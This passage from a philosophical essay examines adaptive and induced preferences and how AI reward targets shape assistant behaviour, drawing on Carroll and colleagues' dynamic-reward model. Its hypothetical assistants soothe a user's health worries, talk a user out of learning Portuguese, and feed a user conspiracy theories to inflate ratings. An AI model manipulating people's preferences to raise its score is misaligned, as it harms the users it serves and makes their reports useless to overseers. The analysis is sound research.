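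But the reply faces the difficulty Harsanyi conceded about true preferences, that nobody can observe them directly. We can't tell how Vasanti ranks a life she has never had just because she stays or doesn't complain. Baber preserves the idea that benefit depends on preferences, but the preferences that matter may be quite different from the ones a survey would find.

### Who gets to say that someone has adapted?

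The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks the whole debate focuses on the wrong thing. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive.

Ordinary cases support him. A girl who realizes that she will never be a professional footballer may lose interest in playing and come to love coaching. She has adapted to what is available, much as the fox did, but hardly anyone would deny that coaching does her good. A woman whose parents brought her up to expect very little may never have wanted more. She has given up no larger ambition, yet her situation seems as troubling as Vasanti's. Being adaptive in Elster's sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be a problem.

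We could ask instead whether a person would stand by her preference if she thought about how she came to have it. The coach probably would, while the fox might not. But this test still relies on the person's own attitudes. The woman who grew up expecting very little may pass it, since she may see nothing wrong with her upbringing.

Outsiders can also see adaptation where there isn't any, an objection the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes about disability. Many disabled people are satisfied with their lives, and other people often dismiss this as making the best of a bad situation. That assumes the situation is bad, which is what the disabled people dispute. It is circular to discount what they say as adaptation and then cite the supposed badness of their lives as proof that they have adapted. Barnes fears that the capability approach would exclude many disabled people's preferences in this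 way.

Her objection doesn't mean we have to take every expression of contentment at face value. In Vasanti's case there is other evidence, beginning with the fact that the abuse hurt her and she disliked it. If the only evidence against a person's satisfaction is that an outsider wouldn't want her life, the outsider may be the one who is wrong.

Khader wants to be able to question a preference without dismissing the person who has it. In her later book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a preference counts as adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it and lived in better conditions. Khader denies that such a person must lack autonomy.

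An aid worker who suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive should talk with her about what is keeping her from a life she would consider good, given the values of her culture. Khader warns against treating the effects of poverty as a fault in the woman's psychology, and against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Aid workers can also miss a trade-off. A woman who eats last may care about her health, but care more about keeping the peace with in-laws who could throw her out.

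This approach needs some view of what flourishing is, so present wants don't decide everything. But it also relies on what the woman would come to want, and the standard cases are compatible with relying on what people would want. The fox would eat the grapes if he could reach them, Vasanti would surely have preferred a marriage without abuse, and Sen's underfed villagers would rather have more food. Any satisfaction they feel now isn't enough to show that they are doing well. But they would want what they are missing if they had a real chance of getting it, so a theory that ties benefit to attitudes of the right kind can count its absence as a loss. To show that benefit doesn't depend on a person's attitudes at all, we would need an example of something that is good for someone who would never care about it, however much she knew and whatever options she had.

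## The case for an objective standard and what must be specified

Health plausibly benefits people whatever they think of it. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, observes that people get no particular pleasure from being healthy and may not notice their health until they fall ill and miss it. Reichlin defends an objective list of goods that includes health, friendship and knowledge.

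Reichlin puts something on his list of goods only if most people want it most of the time, most people who get it welcome it, the satisfaction lasts, people who had overlooked it can come to appreciate it, and people who lose it miss it badly. He treats these attitudes as evidence that a thing is good, not as what makes it good. But a desire theorist can reply that people who overlook their health, like Sen's underfed villagers, would still want it if they thought about it.

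An AI designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the practical argument for an objective target is about what an optimizer will do. Even someone who thinks health matters only because people want it can accept the argument.

### Why lowering someone's standards stops paying

Carroll and colleagues imagined an assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her unhealthy diet because this raised her satisfaction. If its developers had scored it on her health, the soothing would not have raised its score. The same holds for knowledge, relationships and real options, at least to the extent that persuading Alice to want less of them doesn't give her more of them. People also adapt to deprivation, and their satisfaction scores can rise as they do. Developers could still detect the neglect from a health score, which doesn't rise just because people have adapted.

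Other people can also check whether an objective target has been met. A doctor who has never used the assistant can take Alice's blood pressure. If the target is her satisfaction, the best evidence is Alice's own report, which the assistant may have influenced over months of conversation.

The assistant still has a reason to influence her, because her blood pressure depends partly on what she eats. Frightening her might change her diet faster than informing her would, and preventing the assistant from doing so takes a separate rule.

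### What three proposals would have a system pursue

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use the capability approach to set a two-level standard. The lower level is Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation (living with and relating to others), relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each capability. Above those minimums, a system benefits a person by advancing her own considered life plan. A speaker that plays music on command gives most people only a "weak" benefit, because it is convenient but doesn't advance anything they deeply value.

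In their model, a person's resources, abilities and society determine the set $Q$ of lives that she could choose. For each life $b$ in that set, $r(b)$ lists how much of each central capability she would have, and $\theta$ lists the minimums. Her *real freedom* is the set of available lives that reach every minimum:

$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \succeq \theta \,\}.$$

An AI system must leave her at least one such life if she already has one available. It must also not take away the lives that are best by her own plan, unless she can still choose something at least as good.

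Suppose an older woman has three ways of living, and the minimum is 5 for both health and affiliation. (The numbers are invented.)

| Way of living | Health | Affiliation | Reaches both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home with a daily visitor | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| At home alone, with electronic monitoring | 7 | 3 | No |
| In a distant care home | 8 | 4 | No |

If an AI service replaces the visitor and so removes the first option, the service wrongs her. Persuading her that she prefers to be alone doesn't put this right, because she still has no available life that reaches both minimums. But if the visitor remains available and she chooses to live alone, she keeps her real freedom.

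The upper level of the standard does depend on her attitudes, since it uses her own life plan. London and Heidari treat that plan as fixed and leave changes to it for later work, so their model doesn't cover an assistant that gradually replaces her plan with an easier one. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists and don't intend anyone to program it into a machine.

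Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want human flourishing to become a technical target. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that training on preferences can work against users, who may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding. Their standard is only partly objective. It combines pleasure and satisfied desires with the goods on objective lists and the development of virtues, and it leaves users to decide what flourishing means for them.

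A system built this way would help someone finish a task while teaching her to do it on her own next time. Researchers would follow users over long periods to see whether they became more autonomous, skilled and resilient, and would also ask about their mood and loneliness. Because such studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking short-term changes in a user's *sense* of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Relying on these measures brings back part of the risk of manipulation, because flattery can make someone feel competent without teaching her anything.

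In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) considers an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do much of the mental work that people are now paid to do. Ruan argues that prices and purchases would then be weaker evidence of how much people benefit, partly because AI systems could create the wants they satisfy. Ruan defines value as the lasting difference that something makes to people's capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise and taking account of who gains and who loses.

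Suppose two firms install identical AI systems and halve the hours of human work needed for each unit of output. One quickly lays people off and keeps the gains for its shareholders. The other retrains its staff, shares the profits and shortens the working week. The two firms would score about equally on productivity, but the second could do better by Ruan's standard.

Ruan holds that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as the flourishing that comes with a commitment the person understands, endorses on reflection and can revise. Ruan asserts this more than argues for it, and the alternative still relies on the person's attitudes, though better-formed ones. The practical advice that follows is easier to defend. The more power a system has over what people want, the less its developers should rely on engagement or purchases, and the more they need independent measures of well-being.

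Ruan also opposes using this standard as a model's sole reward, and Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. So none of the three proposals would have a machine simply maximize a flourishing score. Their caution is easy to understand once one tries to write such a score for even one good.

### Specifying health

Suppose a developer wants to score Alice's assistant on her health. (The details and numbers here are invented too.) A simple score adds up several aspects of health and requires a minimum level of each:

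$$\text{health score} = \sum_k w_k m_k, \qquad \text{with } m_k \ge \theta_k \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $m_k$ is the measured level of aspect $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $\theta_k$ is its minimum. The developer must make at least seven decisions and can go wrong at each.

1. Choose the items. Health might include protection from stroke, energy, sleep and mood. If the developer leaves out mood, the assistant loses nothing by keeping Alice on a diet that makes her miserable. Lists of goods for a whole life have the same problem. Nussbaum has ten items, Ruan has six kinds of well-being, and Reichlin reports disagreement about religion, play and virtue.

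2. Define each item. London and Heidari mention that people need strong legs to live safely in a two-storey house. If "mobility" means leg strength, the assistant should give Alice exercises. If it means getting around her home safely, a stairlift would also work. An assistant with the first definition would never suggest the stairlift.

3. Weight the items. Suppose a drug would raise Alice's protection from stroke from 4 to 8, but lower her energy from 8 to 5. With equal weights, the drug wins by 6.5 to 6. If energy gets more than four-sevenths of the weight, about 57%, she scores higher without the drug. A modest error in the weights therefore leads to the wrong treatment. London and Heidari avoid weights by keeping the dimensions separate, in which case neither option beats the other and Alice has to choose. That suits a person deciding for herself, but a reward signal has to be a single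 number.

4. Set the minimums. Ruan would allow trade-offs between goods only above certain floors. A floor of 6 for energy rules out the drug, however much it protects Alice from a stroke, while a floor of 5 allows it. London and Heidari let the minimums vary with a person's characteristics, because a profound disability can put the usual level out of reach. But if the developer underestimates what a disabled person could achieve and sets her floor too low, the score will hide the fact that she needs help.

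5. State the exceptions. Alice might be pregnant or dying, or might understand the drug perfectly well and refuse it. Without exceptions, the assistant will keep pressing her to take it. But suppose the developer drops patients who refuse treatment from the assistant's average. The assistant can then raise its average by talking its least healthy patients into refusing.

6. Choose the measures. A cuff can measure Alice's blood pressure, but the developer may have to ask her how much energy she has, and the assistant can influence her answer. The developer also needs a period and a baseline. If Alice's blood pressure falls because she has retired from a stressful job, the assistant has done nothing to earn the credit.

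7. Decide who may revise the standard. Medical knowledge changes, so a standard that nobody can revise will go out of date. If Alice can revise it, the assistant gains by persuading her to lower a floor. If only the developer can, one company decides what counts as health for all its users.

Ruan argues that the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for its developer alone to define value. Laukkonen and colleagues want many institutions and communities to share this power. They describe a project in which a demographically representative group of a thousand people helped draft principles, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project then used to train a language model. They contrast such efforts with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values set by the Communist Party. People can dispute a standard once it is written down, but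 they may have no power to change it.

### Goods that partly consist of attitudes

A blood pressure reading involves no attitude. Knowledge involves belief, which an assistant can change by talking, but the belief also has to be true, so persuasion alone isn't enough to produce knowledge.

Friendship is easier to manipulate because it depends on how Alice and her friends feel about one another. Reichlin describes it as partly a sharing of sentiments, which can make life better even when the friendship is difficult. An assistant scored on friendship can't improve Alice's friendships by convincing her that she has enough friends, since they don't depend on whether she values friendship. But it could try to produce the shared sentiments, perhaps by playing on her fear of being alone. It might even make her fond of the assistant, if the developer's definition counted that as friendship. London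 and Heidari warn that some language models already encourage users to think the models have feelings.

Autonomy is harder still to protect. Ruan's account of agency includes having meaningful options, understanding the consequences, and being able to refuse and to revise one's goals. An outsider can check some of this, such as whether Alice can cancel the service. But if the developer tests whether her goals are her own by asking whether she endorses them, an assistant that has shaped her goals may be able to shape her endorsement too. A list that includes friendship and autonomy therefore protects a person less evenly than the word "objective" suggests. Leaving them out would make the list harder to manipulate but would also omit much of what makes a life good.

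### Paternalism

An objective standard also allows someone else to decide what is good for Alice. London and Heidari give the example of a person who installs a monitoring system to keep an older adult safe, although the older adult cares more about privacy. An AI system with a badly chosen list could repeat that mistake in every home that used it.

London and Heidari reply that the minimums protect options without forcing anyone to use them. A man who works very long hours because he loves his job has lost nothing he is entitled to as long as he could take time off, but he is below the minimum if he has no choice. London and Heidari still accept that society can reasonably take steps to prohibit some extremely dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if it can justify the paternalism.

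London and Heidari's model case of justified paternalism is a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend is right to drag him off because she knows where he wants to go, he doesn't realize his mistake, she has no time to explain, and a tug on the arm inconveniences him less than the wrong journey would. This defence relies on what the man would choose, so it does not support overriding his considered values with a list. London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare, partly because people who intervene often misjudge what others value.

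Consent in advance is safer. Before a night out, someone can install software that stops her from sending messages while she is drunk. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly accept a system that resists a user's impulses if she has authorized it to help with her longer-term goals.

Ruan replies differently, arguing that satisfying preferences isn't neutral either. It favours people who already have more, and it accepts whatever wants people have acquired from their circumstances and institutions. Ruan prefers value judgements that people can see and contest to ones that private companies make out of sight. This is a good answer to a company that optimizes engagement and claims only to give people what they want, but a weaker one to Alice if she has considered the evidence and wants to choose her own diet.

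Protecting people's options without making them use those options also has a drawback. Suppose the developer scores the assistant on whether Alice has access to good treatment, not on whether she gets it. The assistant can book her an appointment, persuade her not to go, and still get full marks. If the developer scores the assistant on her blood pressure instead, it has a reason to get her to the clinic, but also a reason to keep pushing after she has heard the facts and said no.

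## Whether abandoned and induced desires count toward a person's good

When the assistant talked Ana out of learning Portuguese, she lost that desire and gained a desire for free evenings, which she has already satisfied. If satisfying the new desire benefits her as much as learning the language would have, an assistant that aims at her satisfaction is right to persuade her whenever persuasion is easier than teaching. Philosophers have argued about such changes in desire for decades, usually using examples in which a pill causes the change. They disagree about whether a desire still counts toward a person's good once she has abandoned it, and about how much she benefits from satisfying a desire that someone else induced.

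### Desires that depend on their own persistence

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If he wants to swim when the moon rises, he may want this only if he still feels like swimming by then. If he doesn't, he loses nothing by not swimming. Other desires have no such condition. Heathwood (2020) explains Parfit's example of this in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. In a later version of the example, Parfit meets a stranger on a train who has an apparently fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to be cured, whether or not he himself goes on caring about it.

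Personal ideals are usually unconditional too. Bykvist (2007) says in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then.

If Ana took up Portuguese as a hobby, she probably wanted to learn it only while she stayed interested, so she loses nothing when her interest fades. If she wanted to talk to her grandmother in Lisbon, she may have wanted to learn it even if she no longer felt like studying in March. But a conditional desire doesn't protect her from an assistant that ends the desire, because the condition depends only on whether she still has the desire, not on why she lost it.

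Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that changes in a person's desires make it unclear what it means to give him as much as possible of what he wants. A six-year-old may want to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and nobody planning the party 44 years later would feel bound by that. But Brandt also imagined a lifelong sceptic who never wanted a priest at his deathbed and then asks for one when he is dying. It is much less obvious in this case that the latest desire should take priority. Brandt saw no good way to weigh desires held at different times against each other, and preferred to think of welfare as happiness.

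### Whether a lost desire can still do a person good

Baber, who defended preferences against Nussbaum's criticism, thinks some lost desires count. According to the University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being*, Baber holds that a person benefits when something happens that she once wanted unconditionally, even if she no longer wants it. The speaker set out to show that desire theorists must reject this view.

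Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who at 21 loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan one day. By his late twenties he has lost interest, though he has nothing against the country. When he is thirty, his company sends him there for two years. Choo argues that Gary gains nothing from having his old desire fulfilled.

1. A person benefits from a satisfied desire only at a time when she has that desire. Otherwise the thing could benefit her while it left her cold, which is what desire theorists want to avoid.
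2. She can't benefit before she has met all the conditions for benefiting, namely wanting the thing and getting it.
3. At 21 Gary wants to live in Japan but doesn't live there. At thirty he lives there but doesn't want to.
4. So there is no time at which he benefits.

Choo thinks that this holds even if Gary's wish at 21 was unconditional. By the same reasoning, never going wouldn't harm him. Choo admits that not everyone he has asked shares his intuitions about such cases.

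The argument also assumes that every benefit occurs at some particular time. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, denies this. Suppose a writer finishes her greatest work and then falls into a coma, and her manuscript is published while she has no attitudes. No moment in the coma is good for her, but Bykvist thinks the success of her project still makes her life as a whole go better. If he is right, a desire theorist can accept Choo's first two steps for benefits that occur at particular times and still count some lost desires toward a person's good.

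### The pilot and the pill

Dale Dorsey's *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) describes a case of induced desire. Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a pilot. Yu's *Hidden Desires* (2022) adds that Faith would pass the tests and that the pill would replace her old desire with an equally strong one.

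Most people feel that Faith should take the tests. Dorsey agrees, although he accepts that she would be just as well off with the pill. He argues that her reasons come from the things that are good for her rather than from how well off she is overall. Being a pilot becomes good for Faith in the relevant way only if she takes the pill, so it can't be a reason to take it. He adds that counting only informed and rational desires, as Harsanyi does, doesn't help, because the pill could also change what Faith would want if she were informed and rational.

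Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, defends taking the pill. He thinks our judgement about Faith is distorted by our dislike of mind-altering drugs, by how long she has had her ambition, and by the impression that being an astronaut is the greater achievement. He then imagines a case without the drug, in which Faith would come to prefer staying a pilot if she thought about it for longer. She would learn nothing new, but the life of a pilot would start to appeal to her. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that thinking for longer would be a mistake, which is hard to believe.

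Heathwood removes the other two distortions with the case of Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white but would prefer grey if he kept thinking, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. It clearly doesn't matter which colour he chooses. Heathwood concludes that Faith likewise has as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut.

The house is an easy case, though, because Riesen isn't attached to white. Dorsey says in a note that if someone doesn't care whether he satisfies a preference or swaps it for another, the preference hardly represents his values. We can therefore learn little from Riesen's indifference about an ambition that Faith has built her career around.

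Yu tries to explain what is wrong with the pill without changing the desire theory. Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out, such as wanting to keep the desires that make her who she is, or not wanting anything to alter her mind artificially. The pill would frustrate these desires, so she would be worse off taking it. This is plausible for most real people. But if the pill removes these desires too, it frustrates them only for a moment, which is only a small reason not to take it unless desires still count after they are lost.

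### Five views of the pill

Suppose Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 10. Each desire counts once, adding its strength to her score if satisfied and subtracting it if frustrated. The table compares becoming an astronaut with taking the pill in three invented versions of the case. In the last version the new desire is as strong as the old one, but Faith has a 20% chance of failing the tests.

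| What counts | New desire equally strong | New desire three times as strong | 20% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what she wants when she chooses | Astronaut, 10 to −10 | Astronaut, 10 to −10 | Astronaut, 6 to −10 |
| All her desires over her life, while she has them | Tie, 10 each | Pill, 30 to 10 | Pill, 10 to 6 |
| Those, plus unconditional desires she has lost | Astronaut, 10 to 0 | Pill, 20 to 10 | Astronaut, 6 to 0 |
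| Only frustration, while it lasts | Tie, 0 each | Tie, 0 each | Pill, 0 to −2 |
| Only desires she has whatever she chooses | Astronaut, 10 to −10 | Astronaut, 10 to −10 | Astronaut, 6 to −10 |

The first view goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who described a person's future good as what that person would want now if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences. This view gives Faith a reason to refuse even a very strong pill, but it also counts against acquiring tastes that would plainly be good for a person. In Yu's example, someone who has never tried Burmese food prefers Japanese food, but would love Burmese food far more if she tried it.

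The second view, which Heathwood holds, easily accounts for the food but ranks a strong enough pill above the tests. Parfit objected to counting every desire in this way. He imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you always have at hand. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful. On this view, your life would seem to improve with every injection, yet most people would refuse the first one. Parfit therefore suggested counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, such as a preference not to be an addict.

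Heathwood doubts that anyone could want something that badly, know he was getting it, and feel no pleasure. If the doses are pleasant and harmless, he sees little difference between this "addiction" and a daily craving for coffee. A pill could also change global preferences, which further weakens Parfit's suggestion. Faith's preference for a career in space is already close to a global preference.

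The fourth view comes from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who argued in 1998 that we do no good by creating a desire and then satisfying it. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate has what she wants, but we don't seem to have done her any good. Fehige concluded that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences, not having satisfied ones.

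This removes the reward for giving Faith a new desire but leaves a reward for taking away the old one. On this view, if she might fail the tests, she is better off no longer wanting to pass them, and nobody can be better off than a person who wants nothing. An assistant with this target would still have a good reason to make Ana stop caring about Portuguese, though it would have none to make her love her free evenings.

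The last view in the table is a *preference-affecting* view, which holds that it is good to satisfy preferences people have, but neutral to create new preferences and satisfy them. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum essay, defends such views with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him drop them all and spend his days happily reading about science, and his life would go better by every measure of his satisfaction. The essay concludes that if he doesn't want the pill, taking it would be worse for him.

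He can ignore the desires from the pill because they will exist only if he takes it. A young man who refuses to save for old age, by contrast, is neglecting desires that he will have whatever he does. The first and last rows of the table differ in the same way. Faith can plan for desires that she will acquire in any case, but she cannot count desires that depend on her choice.

Heathwood has a good counterexample to leaving induced desires out entirely. Steven has severe depression and doesn't care about the weather. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, and will stay there. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He should obviously take the first. But if the preferences the drugs create don't count, he has no reason to choose it over the second.

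A preference-affecting view can handle Steven's case if frustrating a created preference counts against an option but satisfying one doesn't count in its favour. Creating a preference for warm weather would then count against an option, while creating a preference for cold weather would be neutral. The Burmese food case needs a different answer, perhaps that the diner already wants to enjoy her dinner. The essay also mentions a compromise in which satisfying created preferences does count in favour, but must pass some threshold before it can outweigh the loss of what a person already cares about.

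### Choosing between lives that change what you want

Faith will be content either way. In a case from Bykvist, you will be discontented either way. If you marry, you will adopt exacting ideals of marriage and wish you were single. If you stay single, your standards will be lower and you will wish you were married. One set of numbers that fits the story is:

| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
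|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay single | 8 | 6 |

If the better life for you is the one you actually prefer, then single life is better if you marry, and marriage is better if you stay single. That standard is useless while you are still deciding. Knowing in advance how you would feel wouldn't always help either. It might put you off marriage if you want to be married only on condition that you will like it, but not if you think marriage is sacred.

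Bykvist proposes comparing how you would feel about each life while living it, and ignoring how you would feel about a life you never led. That means comparing the −2 for marrying with the 6 for staying single, so you should stay single.

Bykvist prefers this even when you would rank the two lives the same way whichever one you led. If the top row were 0 and −2, you would prefer marriage in either case, but you would feel indifferent about being married if you were married, and glad of your single life if you were single. He still thinks the single life is better for you.

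Applied to Faith, the rule compares how much she would favour being an astronaut if she were one with how much she would favour being a pilot after taking the pill. Both are 10, so the rule gives her no reason to refuse the pill, and it implies that a slightly stronger pill would be better for her than going to space. The rule sensibly leaves out what you would think of a life you never lead, but it also leaves out what Faith thinks of the pill before she takes it.

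Heathwood accepts this kind of result but doesn't think we have to act on it. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that gradually makes you want them all. You would satisfy far more of your desires than in your present life. He believes he would be better off accepting, but says he wouldn't even consider it, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

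### Attitudes at different times of life

Faith's old ambition was part of her life, unlike the preferences you would have had in a marriage that never happened. Bykvist's later paper uses the same kind of grid for a single life in which a person changes her mind. The numbers below come from *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno 2025), a reply to Bykvist. They describe someone who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and prefers each while she is living it.

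| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes when young | 10 | −5 |
| Her attitudes when old | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist again compares the numbers on the diagonal. Her youth was better for her than her old age, by 10 to 7, because how well she is doing at a time depends only on what she thinks of that time while it lasts. He calls this *diagonalism*. Her attitudes to other times affect the value of her life as a whole. People want things to happen in a certain order and their projects to succeed in the end. So Faith's years as a contented pilot might be as good as her years in space would have been, but her life as a whole would be worse because she never achieved what she had worked toward.

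Moreno thinks that Bykvist treats two different questions as one. To find out how well off the woman is at a time, we should add up everything she cares about at that time, along the rows, which gives 5 for her youth and 4 for her old age. To find out how good a period is for her, we should add up everything she ever thinks about it, down the columns, which gives 7 and 2. Both methods give a total of 9 for her life, but we can't answer either question by adding along the diagonal.

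Bykvist objects to adding along the rows, which sums the attitudes a person holds at one time. In his example, a young woman hates her youth (−2) but looks forward to her future (+2). In old age she loves her life (+4) but hates looking back on her youth (−4). Each row adds up to zero, although her life has surely improved. Moreno replies that the later period is still better *for* her, because the column of her attitudes toward it adds up to 6, while the column for her youth adds up to −6.

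Moreno also explains why the diagonal seems right. A young person who likes grapes usually just wants some now and has no view about whether she should eat them at seventy. If her attitudes to other times are all hypothetical in this way, ignoring them is harmless. But if she does care now about what happens later, Moreno finds it arbitrary to leave that out.

Faith's ambition is of the second kind, since she wants to go to space in the future. On Moreno's account, taking the pill makes her worse off in the years when she had that ambition. It is strange that a pill could affect how well off she was in years that are already over, and Choo would reject this implication for the reason he gives about Gary. Bykvist avoids the oddity but doesn't say how much an abandoned ambition should weigh. On either account, a strong enough new desire could make up for the loss.

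Neither of them is mainly concerned with induced desires. Bykvist assumes that all the attitudes in his grid are equally autonomous, rational and informed, which we would doubt in Ana's case. But he lists an attitude's origin among the things that might affect its weight.

### What it costs to reject the pill

Only the first and last views in the table count against the pill no matter how strong the new desire is. Because they give no credit for satisfying that desire, they have trouble with changes in desire that do seem to help. Yu mentions a man who badly wants to be taller but cannot be. He would probably be better off if he came to like his height, but if only the desires he already has count, it is hard to see what he would gain.

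Counting lost desires gives Ana some protection, but it also holds people to wishes they have outgrown. Restricting the count to unconditional desires excludes the wish the fifty-year-old had at six to ride the roller coaster only if that wish depended on his still wanting to, and it doesn't exclude old ideals. A woman who leaves a strict religion at thirty may once have wanted to obey it for life, whatever she came to think later, and on this view that wish counts against every year of her new life.

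If all of a person's desires count equally, but only while she has them, then desires from a religion she has left no longer count, and neither does the short man's wish to be taller once he has accepted his height. But then Ana's new contentment also counts in full, and so does that of Elster's fox if he really no longer wants the grapes.

It would help if the good of satisfying a desire depended on the desire's origin, because a taste for Burmese food acquired by eating it could then count in full, while a desire produced by a pill counted for less. Heathwood's example of Faith challenges this idea. In one version, she only thinks for longer, gains no information, and ends up with the same desire as if she had taken the pill. Anyone who treats the two cases differently has to explain what thinking adds. Elster wanted to make a similar distinction but admitted that he couldn't define an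 autonomous want.

Ana could end up equally content whether the assistant gave her honest reasons or played on her fears. If she is worse off in the second case, then how she came to be content affects how much she benefits, and a measure of her satisfaction misses this. If she is equally well off in both, the assistant may still have wronged her in the second, but the wrong would not appear in any measure of how well her life is going. Protecting her would then require a separate rule about how the assistant may influence her.

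## Whether choosing which preferences to count removes the incentive to influence

To keep an assistant from gaining by changing Ana's mind, a designer could reward it only for satisfying the preferences she had before it began, or those she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for which preferences to count, and six can still reward influence that the person has good reason to reject.

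### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the system's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' version, the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, allows the reward function to change. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, $S$, and a set of actions, $A$
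- a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person could be in
- a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each cognitive state $\theta$, which gives the person's rating, while in $\theta$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$
- a transition rule $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state

The cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything about the person that affects her ratings, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. An action can affect her next cognitive state, so the system can change how she will rate what it does. A designer who treated $\theta$ as one more fact about the world would still have to choose which ratings to use.

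In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state, which is also where he starts.

| Who is rating | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

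Suppose the system's score at each step is the rating Bob gives at that step. If it shows him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 at each of the other $H-1$ steps, for a total of $100(H-2)$. Doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Over three, influencing Bob scores higher, 100 to 30, and the gap grows with each additional step. But Bob in his natural state would rate those three steps of conspiracy theories at −300.

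To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

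A target creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the person, so no system can get the highest score without influencing her.

The definition includes influence that isn't bad, such as a tutor getting Ana to enjoy Portuguese novels. It also doesn't require the system to benefit from the change itself. A system rewarded only for acting unpredictably would still have an influence incentive if unpredictable behaviour happened to change people. A target with no influence incentive isn't necessarily safe, because a system might choose a policy that influences people and ties for the best score.

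### How far ahead the system plans

Influencing Bob earns the system 110 fewer points than inaction at the first step (−100 instead of 10), but 90 more at every later step. A system that plans far enough ahead will make up any one-time loss of this kind. Even if Bob rated his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −10,000, influencing him would earn more in total than inaction over any horizon of at least 113 steps.

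Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite models with two cognitive states, in which nothing happens by chance and the change in the person is permanent. She starts in state $s_0$ with cognitive state $\theta_0$, and is in state $s_1$ with cognitive state $\theta_1$ just after the change. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the long run, using the ratings she gives at the time. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

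$$\bar r(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0}\, \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon,$$

where $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never change her. Then there is an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, a far-sighted system will change her. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same.

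Making systems short-sighted would not remove every incentive to influence people, because some influence increases a system's reward only in the short run. A news feed optimized only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it gets a click now and the reader's loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to find slower forms of influence, such as getting people addicted.

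No horizon is safe in general. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, not worthwhile with two to five, worthwhile with six to fifteen, and not worthwhile with more than fifteen.

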